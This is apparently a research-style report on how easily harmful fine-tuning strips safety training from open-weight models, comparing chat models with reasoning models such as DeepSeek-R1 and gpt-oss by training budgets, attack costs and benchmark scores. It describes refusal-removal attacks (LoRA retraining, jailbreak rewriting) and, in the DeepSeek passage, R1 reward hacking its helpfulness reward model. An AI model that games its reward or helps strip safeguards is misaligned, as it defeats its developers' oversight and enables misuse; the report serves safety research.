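# Fine-tuning robustness of open-weight reasoning models trained with heavy reinforcement learning

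## What does it mean to strip the safety training from an open-weight model?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to any input, so that anyone can run it and retrain it. Before release, developers usually give such a model safety training, which teaches it to refuse or safely handle harmful requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a fraud. Harmful fine-tuning undoes this training. Someone who has downloaded the model trains it a little further, until it complies with requests it used to refuse. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can filter inputs and outputs, close an account or withdraw the model. Developers can do none of this once the parameters are public, so any remaining protection has to be built into the parameters themselves.

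Fine-tuning robustness is how much of a model's safety behavior remains after a given amount of harmful fine-tuning that preserves its general ability. Studies in 2023 and 2024 found very little of it in chat models, the instruction-tuned models that answer directly. One explanation was that developers had spent so little training on safety, compared with everything before it, that a little more training could cancel it. Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, can be used to test this explanation. Two of the best-known open-weight ones, DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) and OpenAI's gpt-oss (August 2025), went through far more training after the initial stage than earlier chat models had, so their safety training should be harder to remove if the explanation is right.

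### From raw text to a model that refuses

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model processes an enormous amount of text and learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). In symbols, training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to make the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(\text{next token} \mid \text{tokens before it})\right]$$

as small as possible, where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually followed. The result continues text well and has little habit of refusing anything.

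All training after pretraining is called post-training. It normally starts with supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same loss as pretraining, on a much smaller set of example conversations. Each example pairs a request with a good answer, and the model learns to reproduce the answer. In safety training, the request is harmful and the good answer is a refusal or a safe reply.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, something scores them, and training adjusts the parameters to make higher-scoring answers more likely. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), people first compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences and does the scoring. This can train the model to refuse harmful requests if the people comparing answers prefer a refusal to a harmful reply. With automatically checked rewards, a program does the scoring by testing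 whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether a piece of code passes its tests. These checks don't measure whether the model should have helped. They take little compute, so developers can run this kind of RL for a long time, and it is a main source of the long chains of thought in reasoning models.

Distillation is a shortcut to a similar result, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger model's outputs, usually through supervised fine-tuning. A distilled model can reason at length without any RL of its own, so it is a poor test case for claims about heavy RL.

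Fully retraining a published model means adjusting billions of parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of that work. A layer of the model multiplies its input $x$ by a large matrix $W$. LoRA freezes $W$ and adds a correction made of two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, so the output becomes $h = Wx + BAx$. Only $A$ and $B$ change during training. If $W$ is 1,000 by 1,000, it holds a million numbers, whereas an $A$ and $B$ of rank 8 hold 16,000 between them. People can share the correction as a small file and add it to their own copies of the model. LoRA has many innocent uses, but it also lets someone with a single rented processor retrain very large models.

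### What happened to the chat models

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through a paid service, on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories prohibited by the two companies' usage policies, and had GPT-4 grade every response for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of responses graded 5. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it rose from 1.8% to 88.8% after ten examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, it rose from 0.3% to 50.0% after ten examples and was 80.3% after fifty and 80.0% after a hundred.

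Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples took only five updates of Llama's parameters. Meta had put that model through instruction tuning and repeated rounds of RLHF on safety data. Qi and colleagues note that such tuning uses "thousands or millions" of data points, while they used at most a hundred. Harmless data also weakened the models' safety training. One pass over Alpaca, an ordinary instruction-following dataset, raised the harmfulness rate from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Refusal was apparently fragile under further training in general, so an attacker only had to strengthen an effect that ordinary fine-tuning already had.

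A larger model was no more resistant to fine-tuning. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, retrained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat on one graphics processor for under 200 dollars. The original refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%); the retrained version refused 5 (0.6%). It showed no loss of general ability on two standard tests. Its score went from 0.62 to 0.63 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions across academic and professional subjects, and from 0.82 to 0.83 on HellaSwag, which asks for the sensible ending to a passage.

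By 2024, removing a model's safety training had become fast and cheap. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports that standard methods running on one processor can remove it from Llama 3 in five minutes for under 50 cents for the 8-billion-parameter model, and in 45 minutes for under 2.50 dollars for the 70-billion-parameter model. Newer methods cut the times to one minute and thirty minutes, respectively. In 2022, the same kind of job took hundreds of processor-hours.

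How much dangerous help had the lost refusals been holding back? Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, estimated it by multiplying two numbers. One is a model's accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The other is its compliance rate, the share of open-ended dangerous requests that it answers. If $a$ is accuracy and $c$ compliance, the safety gap is the growth in their product when someone removes the safeguards:

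$$\text{safety gap} = a_{\text{after}}\,c_{\text{after}} - a_{\text{before}}\,c_{\text{before}}$$

The table gives biology results for six of their models, before and after fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples. Answer quality is a grade for replies to harmless trivia questions. The last column is calculated from the rounded figures in the other columns.

| Model | Compliance | Accuracy | Answer quality | Safety gap |
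|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.02 → 0.58 | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.80 → 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 → 0.73 | 0.73 → 0.73 | 0.93 → 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.03 → 0.80 | 0.85 → 0.85 | 0.97 → 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.74 → 0.51 | 0.51 → 0.45 | 0.69 → 0.55 | −0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.43 → 0.98 | 0.75 → 0.75 | 0.93 → 0.88 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.21 → 0.92 | 0.84 → 0.84 | 0.97 → 0.89 | 0.60 |

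Accuracy hardly changes except in the smallest model, so safety training had been hiding knowledge the models still had. The gap widens with size because larger models know more. The product is a rough proxy, since the accuracy figure comes from harmless questions and may overstate the ability of a model that is worse at the dangerous ones. Dombrowski and colleagues also point out that the safeguards in these models were limited to methods such as supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization, a simpler relative of RLHF. These are the lightly post-trained models that the explanation based on size applies to.

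### The explanation from size

*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) lists some of the proposed explanations for this fragility. Safety training may mostly alter the first few tokens of a response, depend on a small fraction of the model's neurons, or act through a single refusal direction in its internal activations. The hypothesis tested here is that safety training is easy to remove because it is a tiny share of a model's total training, and that a much larger post-training budget should therefore make it harder to remove.

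Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, gave the first half of this a formal shape. They treat a model as a compressor of everything it has learned from, since a model that predicts a text well can also encode it in few bits. Then they add a small new dataset and work out how much worse the model becomes at compressing each of the old ones. Under their assumptions the damage to each old dataset is inversely proportional to its size. Write $|D_i|$ for the size of dataset $i$ and $\Delta D_{\text{KL}}$ for how far the model's output distribution has moved away from that dataset. Then

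$$|D_i| \cdot \Delta D_{\text{KL}}(i) \approx \text{the same value for every } i$$

They compare pretraining data and safety data to a stiff spring and a weak one joined end to end. The same force acts on both, but the weak spring stretches much further. If there were ten thousand times as much pretraining data as safety data, a small disturbance would move the model about ten thousand times further from the safety data than from the pretraining data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) also holds that pretraining has an orders of magnitude stronger pull on behavior.

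In experiments by Ji and colleagues, more safety data made models less robust to later unsafe training, although a quick reading of the formula suggests the opposite. They trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe data started out safer, but their safety fell faster and they ended up less safe than the others. The initial drop was also steeper in larger models (they compared Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in models with more pretraining (TinyLlama at 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens). Ten thousand examples are very few compared with trillions of tokens, so these results don't rule out that far more safety data would increase robustness, but it would be rash to assume so by extrapolating from small datasets.

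The hypothesis also doesn't specify whether total post-training or safety training has to grow. RL on mathematics increases only the former. In the spring analogy, a large block of mathematics is another stiff spring, and the safety data become an even smaller share of the whole. Heavy RL would therefore have to strengthen refusals indirectly, perhaps because a model that reasons at length also reasons about whether it should help.

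### Counting refusals and counting harm

The simplest measure of safety behavior is the refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. Researchers often count refusals by searching responses for stock apologies. This takes little effort, but it wrongly counts a response as compliance if it contains no stock apology and gives no help.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write out a common version for $n$ requests with up to $K$ responses to each:

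$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{at least one of the } K \text{ responses to request } i \text{ counts as harmful}\right]$$

The result then depends on the number of attempts, $K$, and on how success is judged. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is $1 - 0.99^{90}$, or about 60%, even though the model is no weaker than on the first attempt. The choice of judge can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues tested jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals without any retraining, on three open-weight models. One attack based on translation had an ASR of 96.0% when any response without refusal phrases counted as a success, but 2.7% when a language model graded the content. Of the 50 responses they inspected from one of the models, 31 had only translated the request back into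 English.

The grading instructions behind that 2.7% come from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. A language model reads the request and the response, decides whether the response is a refusal ($r = 1$) or not ($r = 0$), and rates how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling, the StrongREJECT score is

$$\text{score} = (1 - r)\times\frac{s + c - 2}{8}$$

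which runs from 0 to 1. A compliant response with ratings of 4 and 3 scores 5/8, or 0.625. A compliant response that is as vague and unconvincing as possible scores 0, the same as a refusal. Against human labels for 1,361 responses, phrase-matching overstated harm by 0.48 on average on a 0-to-1 scale, and StrongREJECT by 0.01. An average score still hides something: 0.5 can mean that a model answered half the requests fully, or all of them half-usefully.

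Reasoning models produce a chain of thought as well as an answer, so evaluators must also choose whether to grade the chain of thought. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) gave the grader only the request and the final response. Under that rule, a model scores zero if it works out harmful details in its chain of thought but leaves them out of its answer by declining. Whether that score is right depends on who can read the chain of thought, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can read it.

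### Why the final score is a poor measure of resistance

Fine-tuning may damage a model so badly that it stops refusing requests but can't give useful answers. Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks which get past safety training tend to reduce a model's ability as well, and the same can happen with retraining. This probably explains the unusual result for Qwen2.5-0.5B in the table above. That model complied with most dangerous requests from the start, and after harmful fine-tuning its compliance fell from 0.74 to 0.51 while its answers to trivia questions also got worse. The drop in compliance probably reflects lost ability rather than improved safety. For this reason, studies measure general ability alongside harm, and some limit how much ability a model can lose. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), for example, counts only attacks that lower a model's score on a general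 knowledge test by at most 10%.

The choice of ability test also matters. Llama-3.1-8B's multiple-choice accuracy stayed at 0.73, while the quality of its open-ended answers dropped from 0.93 to 0.70. That study measured multiple-choice accuracy from the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D, so a model could pass without being able to write a decent paragraph. In reasoning models, the ability most at risk may be the chain of thought, and a test of recalled facts could miss its loss.

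Even with ability held steady, the final score says little about resistance, because most models end up near the top of the scale. It is more informative to ask what it cost to get there. Rosati and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, define resistance in terms of the attacker's budget. Let $f(t)$ be the model's harmfulness after $t$ steps of harmful fine-tuning and $\phi$ the highest level that the defender will accept. The cost of breaking the model is

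$$t^{*}(\phi) = \min\{\,t : f(t) > \phi\,\}$$

A model has weak resistance if $t^{*}$ exceeds the attacker's budget, and strong resistance if harmfulness never passes $\phi$ at any budget. The budget can be measured in examples, processor-hours or money instead of steps. Comparing models at a single budget can understate how much they differ in resistance. In Qi and colleagues' results, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat differed modestly after 100 examples, with harmfulness rates of 91.8% and 80.0%. But GPT-3.5 Turbo had passed 80% with ten examples, whereas Llama needed between ten and fifty, up to five times as many.

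Comparing models by how much their compliance rises can be misleading, because they start at different rates. In the biology results above, compliance rose by 73 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and by 55 for Qwen2.5-7B, but Qwen finished at 98% and Llama at 73%. Qwen's rise was smaller because the original model already complied with 43% of the requests.

One common remedy is to compare changes in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which stretch the scale near 0 and 1. The choice of scale can greatly affect the comparison, as an example with invented numbers shows. Model A initially refuses 90% of a set of 200 harmful requests, and Model B refuses 60% of the same set. Both models then go through the same harmful fine-tuning.

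| Invented example | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Rise in percentage points | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 of 200 (10%) | 190 of 200 (95%) | 85 | 5.14 |
| Model B | 80 of 200 (40%) | 199 of 200 (99.5%) | 59.5 | 5.70 |

Model B held up better in percentage points, but Model A did in log-odds, because that scale gives heavy weight to increases from 95% towards 100%. The log-odds ranking would have reversed if the judge had marked just one of Model B's 199 harmful answers as harmless, since Model B's rise would have shrunk to 5.00. Also, if a model starts with no harmful answers, its log-odds are minus infinity, so the analyst has to add a correction, and the size of that correction affects the result.

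Measuring how much fine-tuning a model needs to reach a harmfulness threshold avoids the ceiling effect, but the result still depends partly on how safe the model was at the start. Suppose Model B starts at 40% harmful responses and passes 80% after 20 training examples, while Model A starts lower, reaches 40% after 40 examples and passes 80% after 60. Model A needs three times as many examples in total, but only because it refused more at the start. From 40%, both models need 20. This may not matter to a developer worried about misuse, since Model A still takes more examples to reach the threshold. Someone who wants to know whether a kind of training makes refusals harder to remove needs the whole curve of harm against amount of fine-tuning. A model's initial safety doesn't always predict its resistance to fine-tuning. In *Safe LoRA* (2024), Llama 3 was less safe than Llama 2 before any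 tampering, yet its safety training took stronger fine-tuning to remove.

### An experiment that would settle it

A controlled test of the hypothesis would start from copies of one pretrained model. Every copy would get the same supervised fine-tuning and the same safety data, at the same point in the sequence, because later training can weaken the effects of earlier training, as the Alpaca result suggests. The copies would differ in whether they received no RL with automatically checked rewards, a little, or a lot. Two extra copies would help interpret a positive result. One would get the additional training as supervised fine-tuning, to separate the effect of RL from the effect of more training. The other would get the additional RL on safety, to test whether the result depends on the total amount of RL or on what the RL is used to train.

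All the copies would then face the same attack, repeated several times on each to show how much the results vary by chance, with harm and ability measured along the way. For a fair comparison, the attacker should have the same data and put the same effort into finding good settings for each copy, because identical settings may happen to suit one copy and not another. The copies should also face more than one kind of attack. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four methods that modify a model to resist harmful retraining, changing one part of the attacker's setup at a time: the harmful data, the way of adapting the model, or its starting parameters. Much of the protection disappeared, and in many cases the protected model relearned the harmful capability nearly as well as an unprotected one. Most of those experiments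 used image models and only some used language models, but language models also need testing against several attacks. A defence should be judged by the cost of the cheapest attack that works, which can fall steeply within two years, as the figures in *Badllama 3* show.

Released models fall well short of this design. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 2-Chat differ in pretraining data, size, architecture and safety training as well as in RL, and any of these could explain a difference in robustness. Comparisons are most informative when two models share a base, as DeepSeek-R1 and the chat model DeepSeek-V3 do.

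## How much larger did post-training become, and how much of it was about safety?

The Chinese company DeepSeek built DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 from the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for an hour), while V3's post-training took 5,000, or 0.2% as much. DeepSeek then used 147,000 GPU-hours to train R1 and its precursor, about thirty times V3's post-training and 5.5% of the pretraining. Most of this reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers to problems in mathematics, code and science. Other developers' figures follow the same pattern. Total post-training certainly grew, but there is much less evidence that safety training did.

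### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek first made an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying RL directly to V3-Base with no supervised fine-tuning. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company describes the method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes 16 answers to each question, and a program gives each answer a reward $r_i$. Training then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

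$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Answers with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers to a mathematics problem are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, each correct answer gets an $A_i$ of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, so R1-Zero's 10,400 steps covered about 5.3 million answers. The rewards depended only on whether the final answer was right and whether the response had the required format, and R1-Zero received no safety training. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

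R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek used a longer sequence:

1. **Initial supervised fine-tuning.** DeepSeek trained V3-Base on thousands of reasoning examples that R1-Zero had written and that V3 and human annotators had tidied up.
2. **RL on reasoning.** This worked much as it had for R1-Zero, with an extra reward for keeping the chain of thought in one language.
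3. **Larger supervised fine-tuning.** The model from the previous step generated about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 others, including writing, translation and factual questions, and reused part of V3's training data for them.
4. **RL on reasoning and preferences.** This lasted 1,700 steps. In the last 400, DeepSeek added general requests and rewards for being helpful and harmless.

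The larger round of supervised fine-tuning started again from V3-Base, so the released R1 directly went through only the final 1,700 steps of RL. All the earlier RL, including R1-Zero's 10,400 steps, affected it only through training examples. R1 is therefore a less direct test of heavy RL than the size of the project suggests.

Training R1-Zero took 101,000 of the 147,000 GPU-hours, training R1 took 41,000, and creating training examples took 5,000. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the total cost was $294,000. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that this was in addition to roughly $6 million for the base model.

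V3 is also an imperfect control for R1, because DeepSeek used models from the R1 series to teach V3 some of their reasoning ability and also trained R1 on V3's data.

### The share of R1's training that concerned safety

The larger round of supervised fine-tuning used 804,745 examples, 75% of them mathematics and code. General requests made up 22% of the examples but only about 6% of the tokens, because their answers were much shorter. Any refusal examples would be in this general group, but DeepSeek does not report their number separately.

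DeepSeek lists about 166,000 RL prompts, of which 12,000 (7%) test harmlessness. But the model saw general prompts, which include the harmlessness ones, only in the last 400 steps of the final RL stage. If those steps also used 32 questions each, they covered 12,800 questions. Even if all of these were general prompts, drawn in proportion to the dataset, only about 2,000 would have concerned harmlessness, less than 4% of the questions in that stage. This estimate is rough because DeepSeek doesn't publish the actual mixture.

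DeepSeek trained one reward model to score responses for safety, using 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe, and another to score helpfulness, using 66,000 pairs of responses. The 106,000 safety examples trained the reward model rather than R1, which was trained on that model's scores for a much smaller set of prompts. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, but the safety model scored the whole response, including the chain of thought, so DeepSeek was training R1 to reason safely as well as to answer safely.

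A short RL stage can still change a model a great deal. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, reports scores before and after the final RL stage. Accuracy on AIME rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%, but the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which estimates how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model, rose from 62.1% to 87.6%. The preference rewards probably explain much of that jump. AlpacaEval doesn't measure safety, so the result shows only that a model's general way of answering can change after relatively little RL.

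DeepSeek had a practical reason to keep this part short. When it trained R1 for longer against the helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. R1 had learned to exploit flaws in the reward model, which is known as reward hacking. A program that checks mathematical answers is much harder to exploit, so developers can train against it for thousands of steps. Safety training usually needs a learned reward model, because no simple program can determine whether a reply is harmful. This difference helps explain why RL budgets could grow so quickly without a similar increase in safety training.

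### Why the distilled R1 models are a weak test

Alongside R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models with names such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They take little compute to run and retrain, which makes them convenient for experiments, but DeepSeek did not train them with RL. It took existing models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families and trained them for two or three passes on the same 800,000 examples it had used for R1.

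Those examples came from before R1's final RL stage, so the distilled models never learned from answers shaped by the harmlessness rewards. Five of the six also started from models without a chat model's safety training: Qwen2.5-Math at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 at 14 and 32 billion, and Llama-3.1-8B. The 70-billion-parameter version started from an instruction-tuned model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. If a distilled model quickly stops refusing harmful requests, the most likely explanation is that it had little safety training to begin with.

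A model can reason well without having had much RL. DeepSeek ran more than 10,000 steps of RL on Qwen2.5-32B, and the resulting model solved 47.0% of the AIME 2024 problems. Its distilled model, built on the same base with supervised fine-tuning alone, solved 72.6%. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family (2025), the largest models went through several stages of RL, but Alibaba trained most of the smaller ones by distillation.

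### What OpenAI discloses about gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes, with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI trained both models with RL techniques similar to those it used for o3, one of its closed reasoning models, on problems in coding, mathematics, science and other areas. OpenAI also taught them to browse the web, run Python code and call functions that a developer supplies.

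For safety, OpenAI used deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety policies before it answers. In the original version, which OpenAI published in 2024, a reasoning model receives a harmful or borderline request along with the relevant policy and writes a chain of thought that applies the policy. Another model filters the results. Supervised fine-tuning then uses the good examples with the policy text removed from the prompt, so the trained model has to recall the policy. During the RL stage that follows, a grader with access to the policy scores the answers.

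Deliberative alignment ties safety to reasoning more closely than R1's harmlessness rewards do. Those rewards scored how safe R1's responses were, while deliberative alignment also trains a model on worked examples of why a request is or isn't acceptable. OpenAI says it used this method to teach gpt-oss to refuse a wide range of requests, resist jailbreaks and prioritize system instructions over user instructions. If heavy RL on reasoning can strengthen refusals indirectly, gpt-oss is therefore more likely than R1 to show it.

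OpenAI doesn't publish how many examples or how much compute it used to post-train gpt-oss, or how it divided that training between safety and capability. In a passage on pretraining, it reports 2.1 million GPU-hours for the larger model's training run, but it doesn't say whether the figure includes RL. Outsiders therefore can't calculate what share of the training was post-training. It's reasonable to infer that gpt-oss had heavy RL because it is similar to o3 and produces long chains of thought, which average over 20,000 tokens per AIME problem in the smaller model.

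OpenAI also filtered harmful material out of the pretraining data, in particular hazardous knowledge about biology. This gives gpt-oss a protection that doesn't depend on refusals, because the model can't output information it never learned. Any resistance gpt-oss shows on dangerous biology might therefore come from the filter instead of post-training.

### Budgets in other open models

The clearest accounts come from Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data, intermediate versions and final parameters. Each size comes as a reasoning model, Think, and a chat model, Instruct. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives GPU-hours for each. The table compares these figures with DeepSeek's, with percentages calculated from the published hours where these exist.

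| Model | Type | Base training (GPU-hours) | Post-training (GPU-hours) | Post-training as a share of base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 2,664,000 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with R1-Zero | Reasoning | 2,664,000 | 147,000 | 5.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Chat | 246,513 | 4,169 | 1.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | Reasoning | 246,513 | 10,046 | 4.1% |
| Olmo 3 32B Instruct | Chat | 1,120,912 | 7,128 | 0.6% |
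| Olmo 3 32B Think | Reasoning | 1,120,912 | 96,561 | 8.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Reasoning | – | – | Over 10% |

The Olmo percentages are slightly too low because the base figure includes supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples that both versions share. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports elapsed time instead, with about 47 days for pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model and 9 for post-training. Post-training therefore took 19% as long as pretraining, a higher figure partly because the team ran each post-training stage several times to find good settings.

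RL continued for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to produce the later Olmo 3.1 Think, which adds about 113,000 GPU-hours. This is more than the entire post-training figure for Olmo 3 Think, so that figure can't already include it. Together, the two amount to roughly 19% of base training, the highest share that can be calculated from these accounts.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pretraining cost, about fifty times V3's share a year earlier. DeepSeek used large-scale RL to train separate specialists in six domains, none of them safety: mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent tasks, coding agents and search agents. The specialists then produced training data for the final model, which went through thousands more steps of RL on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences together. DeepSeek combined these to avoid the forgetting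 that can occur when one kind of training follows another.

The successor, V4, depends even less directly on RL. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek again used supervised fine-tuning and RL to train specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following. DeepSeek then trained a single model to match the specialists' probabilities on text that this model had itself generated. In V4's model card, DeepSeek (2026) gives neither the post-training budget nor the amount of safety training.

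### GPU-hours overstate how much the model learned

RL uses a lot of compute mainly because the model has to generate so many long answers. Morrison and colleagues found that generating answers, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens, used 87% of the energy for Olmo 3 32B Think's post-training after the shared stages. The processors that updated the parameters were idle about 75% of the time, waiting for new answers.

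Measured in tokens, post-training was still tiny compared with pretraining in the models with the largest published budgets. The RL updates for Olmo 3 32B Think processed about 18.7 billion tokens, 33 times as many as for Instruct but only 0.3% of the 5.5 trillion used in the main pretraining run. R1's 800,000 supervised examples contained about 4.3 billion tokens, or 0.03% of V3-Base's 14.8 trillion. Token counts matter here because the spring formula from Ji and colleagues depends on the amount of data.

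Tokens are also an imperfect measure, because the formula describes models that learn to predict a fixed dataset, whereas RL repeatedly rewards or discourages answers the model writes itself. One token of RL may change behavior more than one token of pretraining. Even so, a post-training share of 5% or 10% in GPU-hours doesn't mean that post-training has 5% or 10% as much influence on the model as pretraining.

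### Did safety training grow as well?

A single safety dataset can be a small part of post-training, as CoCoNot is in Olmo 3. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the mixture of 2.1 million supervised examples and 150,000 preference pairs for the Instruct version. CoCoNot supplies 10,957 of the examples (0.5%) and 2,203 of the pairs (1.5%), while three datasets of synthetic mathematics problems supply about 220,000 examples. CoCoNot's share is a minimum for safety as a whole, since other datasets can also teach refusals. Training after supervised fine-tuning did not reliably improve safety. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that neither final 7-billion-parameter version was as safe as Instruct had been after supervised fine-tuning.

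It isn't clear whether R1 received more safety training than older chat models. Meta's report on Llama 2 (2023) describes more than a million human comparisons of answers for helpfulness and safety, while DeepSeek's two reward models used a total of 172,000 labeled items. The two kinds of data aren't directly comparable, and automatic labels may be more consistent than human ones. Still, fine-tuning on ten harmful examples undid much of Llama-2-7b-Chat's safety training, so a similar amount of safety data would not be enough reason to expect R1 to resist fine-tuning much better.

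The hypothesis predicts that R1 should be clearly harder to retrain than V3 if total post-training protects refusals, because R1's post-training used about thirty times as many GPU-hours. If the amount of safety training matters instead, the published figures give little reason to expect a large difference. The figures don't support a prediction for gpt-oss, since OpenAI may have expanded safety training along with the rest of post-training.

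Neither developer presented the extra training as a defence against tampering. Guo and colleagues warn that further fine-tuning could compromise the safety protections of a public model like R1. OpenAI expected that determined attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss to get past its refusals, and before release it tested versions that it had retrained for harmful use.

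## How safe are reasoning models before anyone tampers with them?

A released model may refuse most harmful requests even if its refusals are easy to remove. Llama-2-7b-Chat, for example, was very safe on release but lost much of its safety training after fine-tuning on ten harmful examples. Reasoning models differ widely in how safe they are before tampering. DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled versions answer many harmful requests, while gpt-oss answers very few.

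### DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tested R1, V3 and two much smaller chat models on 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. A classifier called Llama Guard flagged harmful responses, and the table gives the percentage flagged. The number of requests in each category is calculated from the published percentages.

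| Category (requests) | R1 | V3 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Gemma-2-9B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, drugs (28) | 46.4 | 3.6 | 7.1 | 3.6 |
| Cybercrime (40) | 42.5 | 35.0 | 30.0 | 0.0 |
| Misinformation (34) | 58.8 | 50.0 | 14.7 | 0.0 |
| Illegal activity (58) | 12.1 | 3.4 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| General harm (21) | 9.5 | 4.8 | 14.3 | 0.0 |
| Harassment (19) | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
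| All (200) | 30.0 | 18.0 | 13.5 | 0.5 |

R1 gave harmful responses to 60 of 200 requests, and V3 to 36. Half of the difference comes from the chemical and biological category, where R1 gave 13 harmful responses and V3 gave one. With so few requests, the overall gap of 12 percentage points is uncertain by about 8 points either way.

R1 never went through V3's post-training, so its lower safety doesn't show that reasoning training took away safety that V3 had. R1 may be less safe because reasoning training weakened its refusals, or because its safety training was less effective. Marjanović and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, calling the result unsurprising for a model without extensive safety training. R1 also has less safety to lose, so a smaller rise in harmful answers after fine-tuning wouldn't show that it was more robust than V3.

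In a second experiment, the team had R1 rewrite the requests as jailbreaks, which raised the share of harmful responses to 72.5% for R1, 66.0% for V3, 76.0% for Llama and 73.0% for Gemma. Gemma had been by far the safest model on the plain requests but ended up about level with R1, so a low initial rate doesn't guarantee resistance to jailbreaks. The experiment didn't test fine-tuning, but a low initial rate doesn't guarantee robustness to that either.

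### Chat models against distilled reasoning models

In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (June 2026), Kini, Reddy and colleagues found a much larger gap between instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models and distilled R1 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They tested both groups on HADES, a set of adversarial prompts about topics such as violence, fraud and self-harm, and scored only the final answers. The average safety score, which is 100% minus the ASR, was 80% for the instruction-tuned models and 20% for the distilled ones. Because they reported this result as an average, it isn't clear how much individual models differed.

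The instruction-tuned models are also imperfect baselines for measuring how much safety the reasoning training removed, because none of the four distilled models in this study started from a safety-trained chat model. The 60-point gap shows only how much safety someone gives up by choosing a distilled model over a chat model of similar size.

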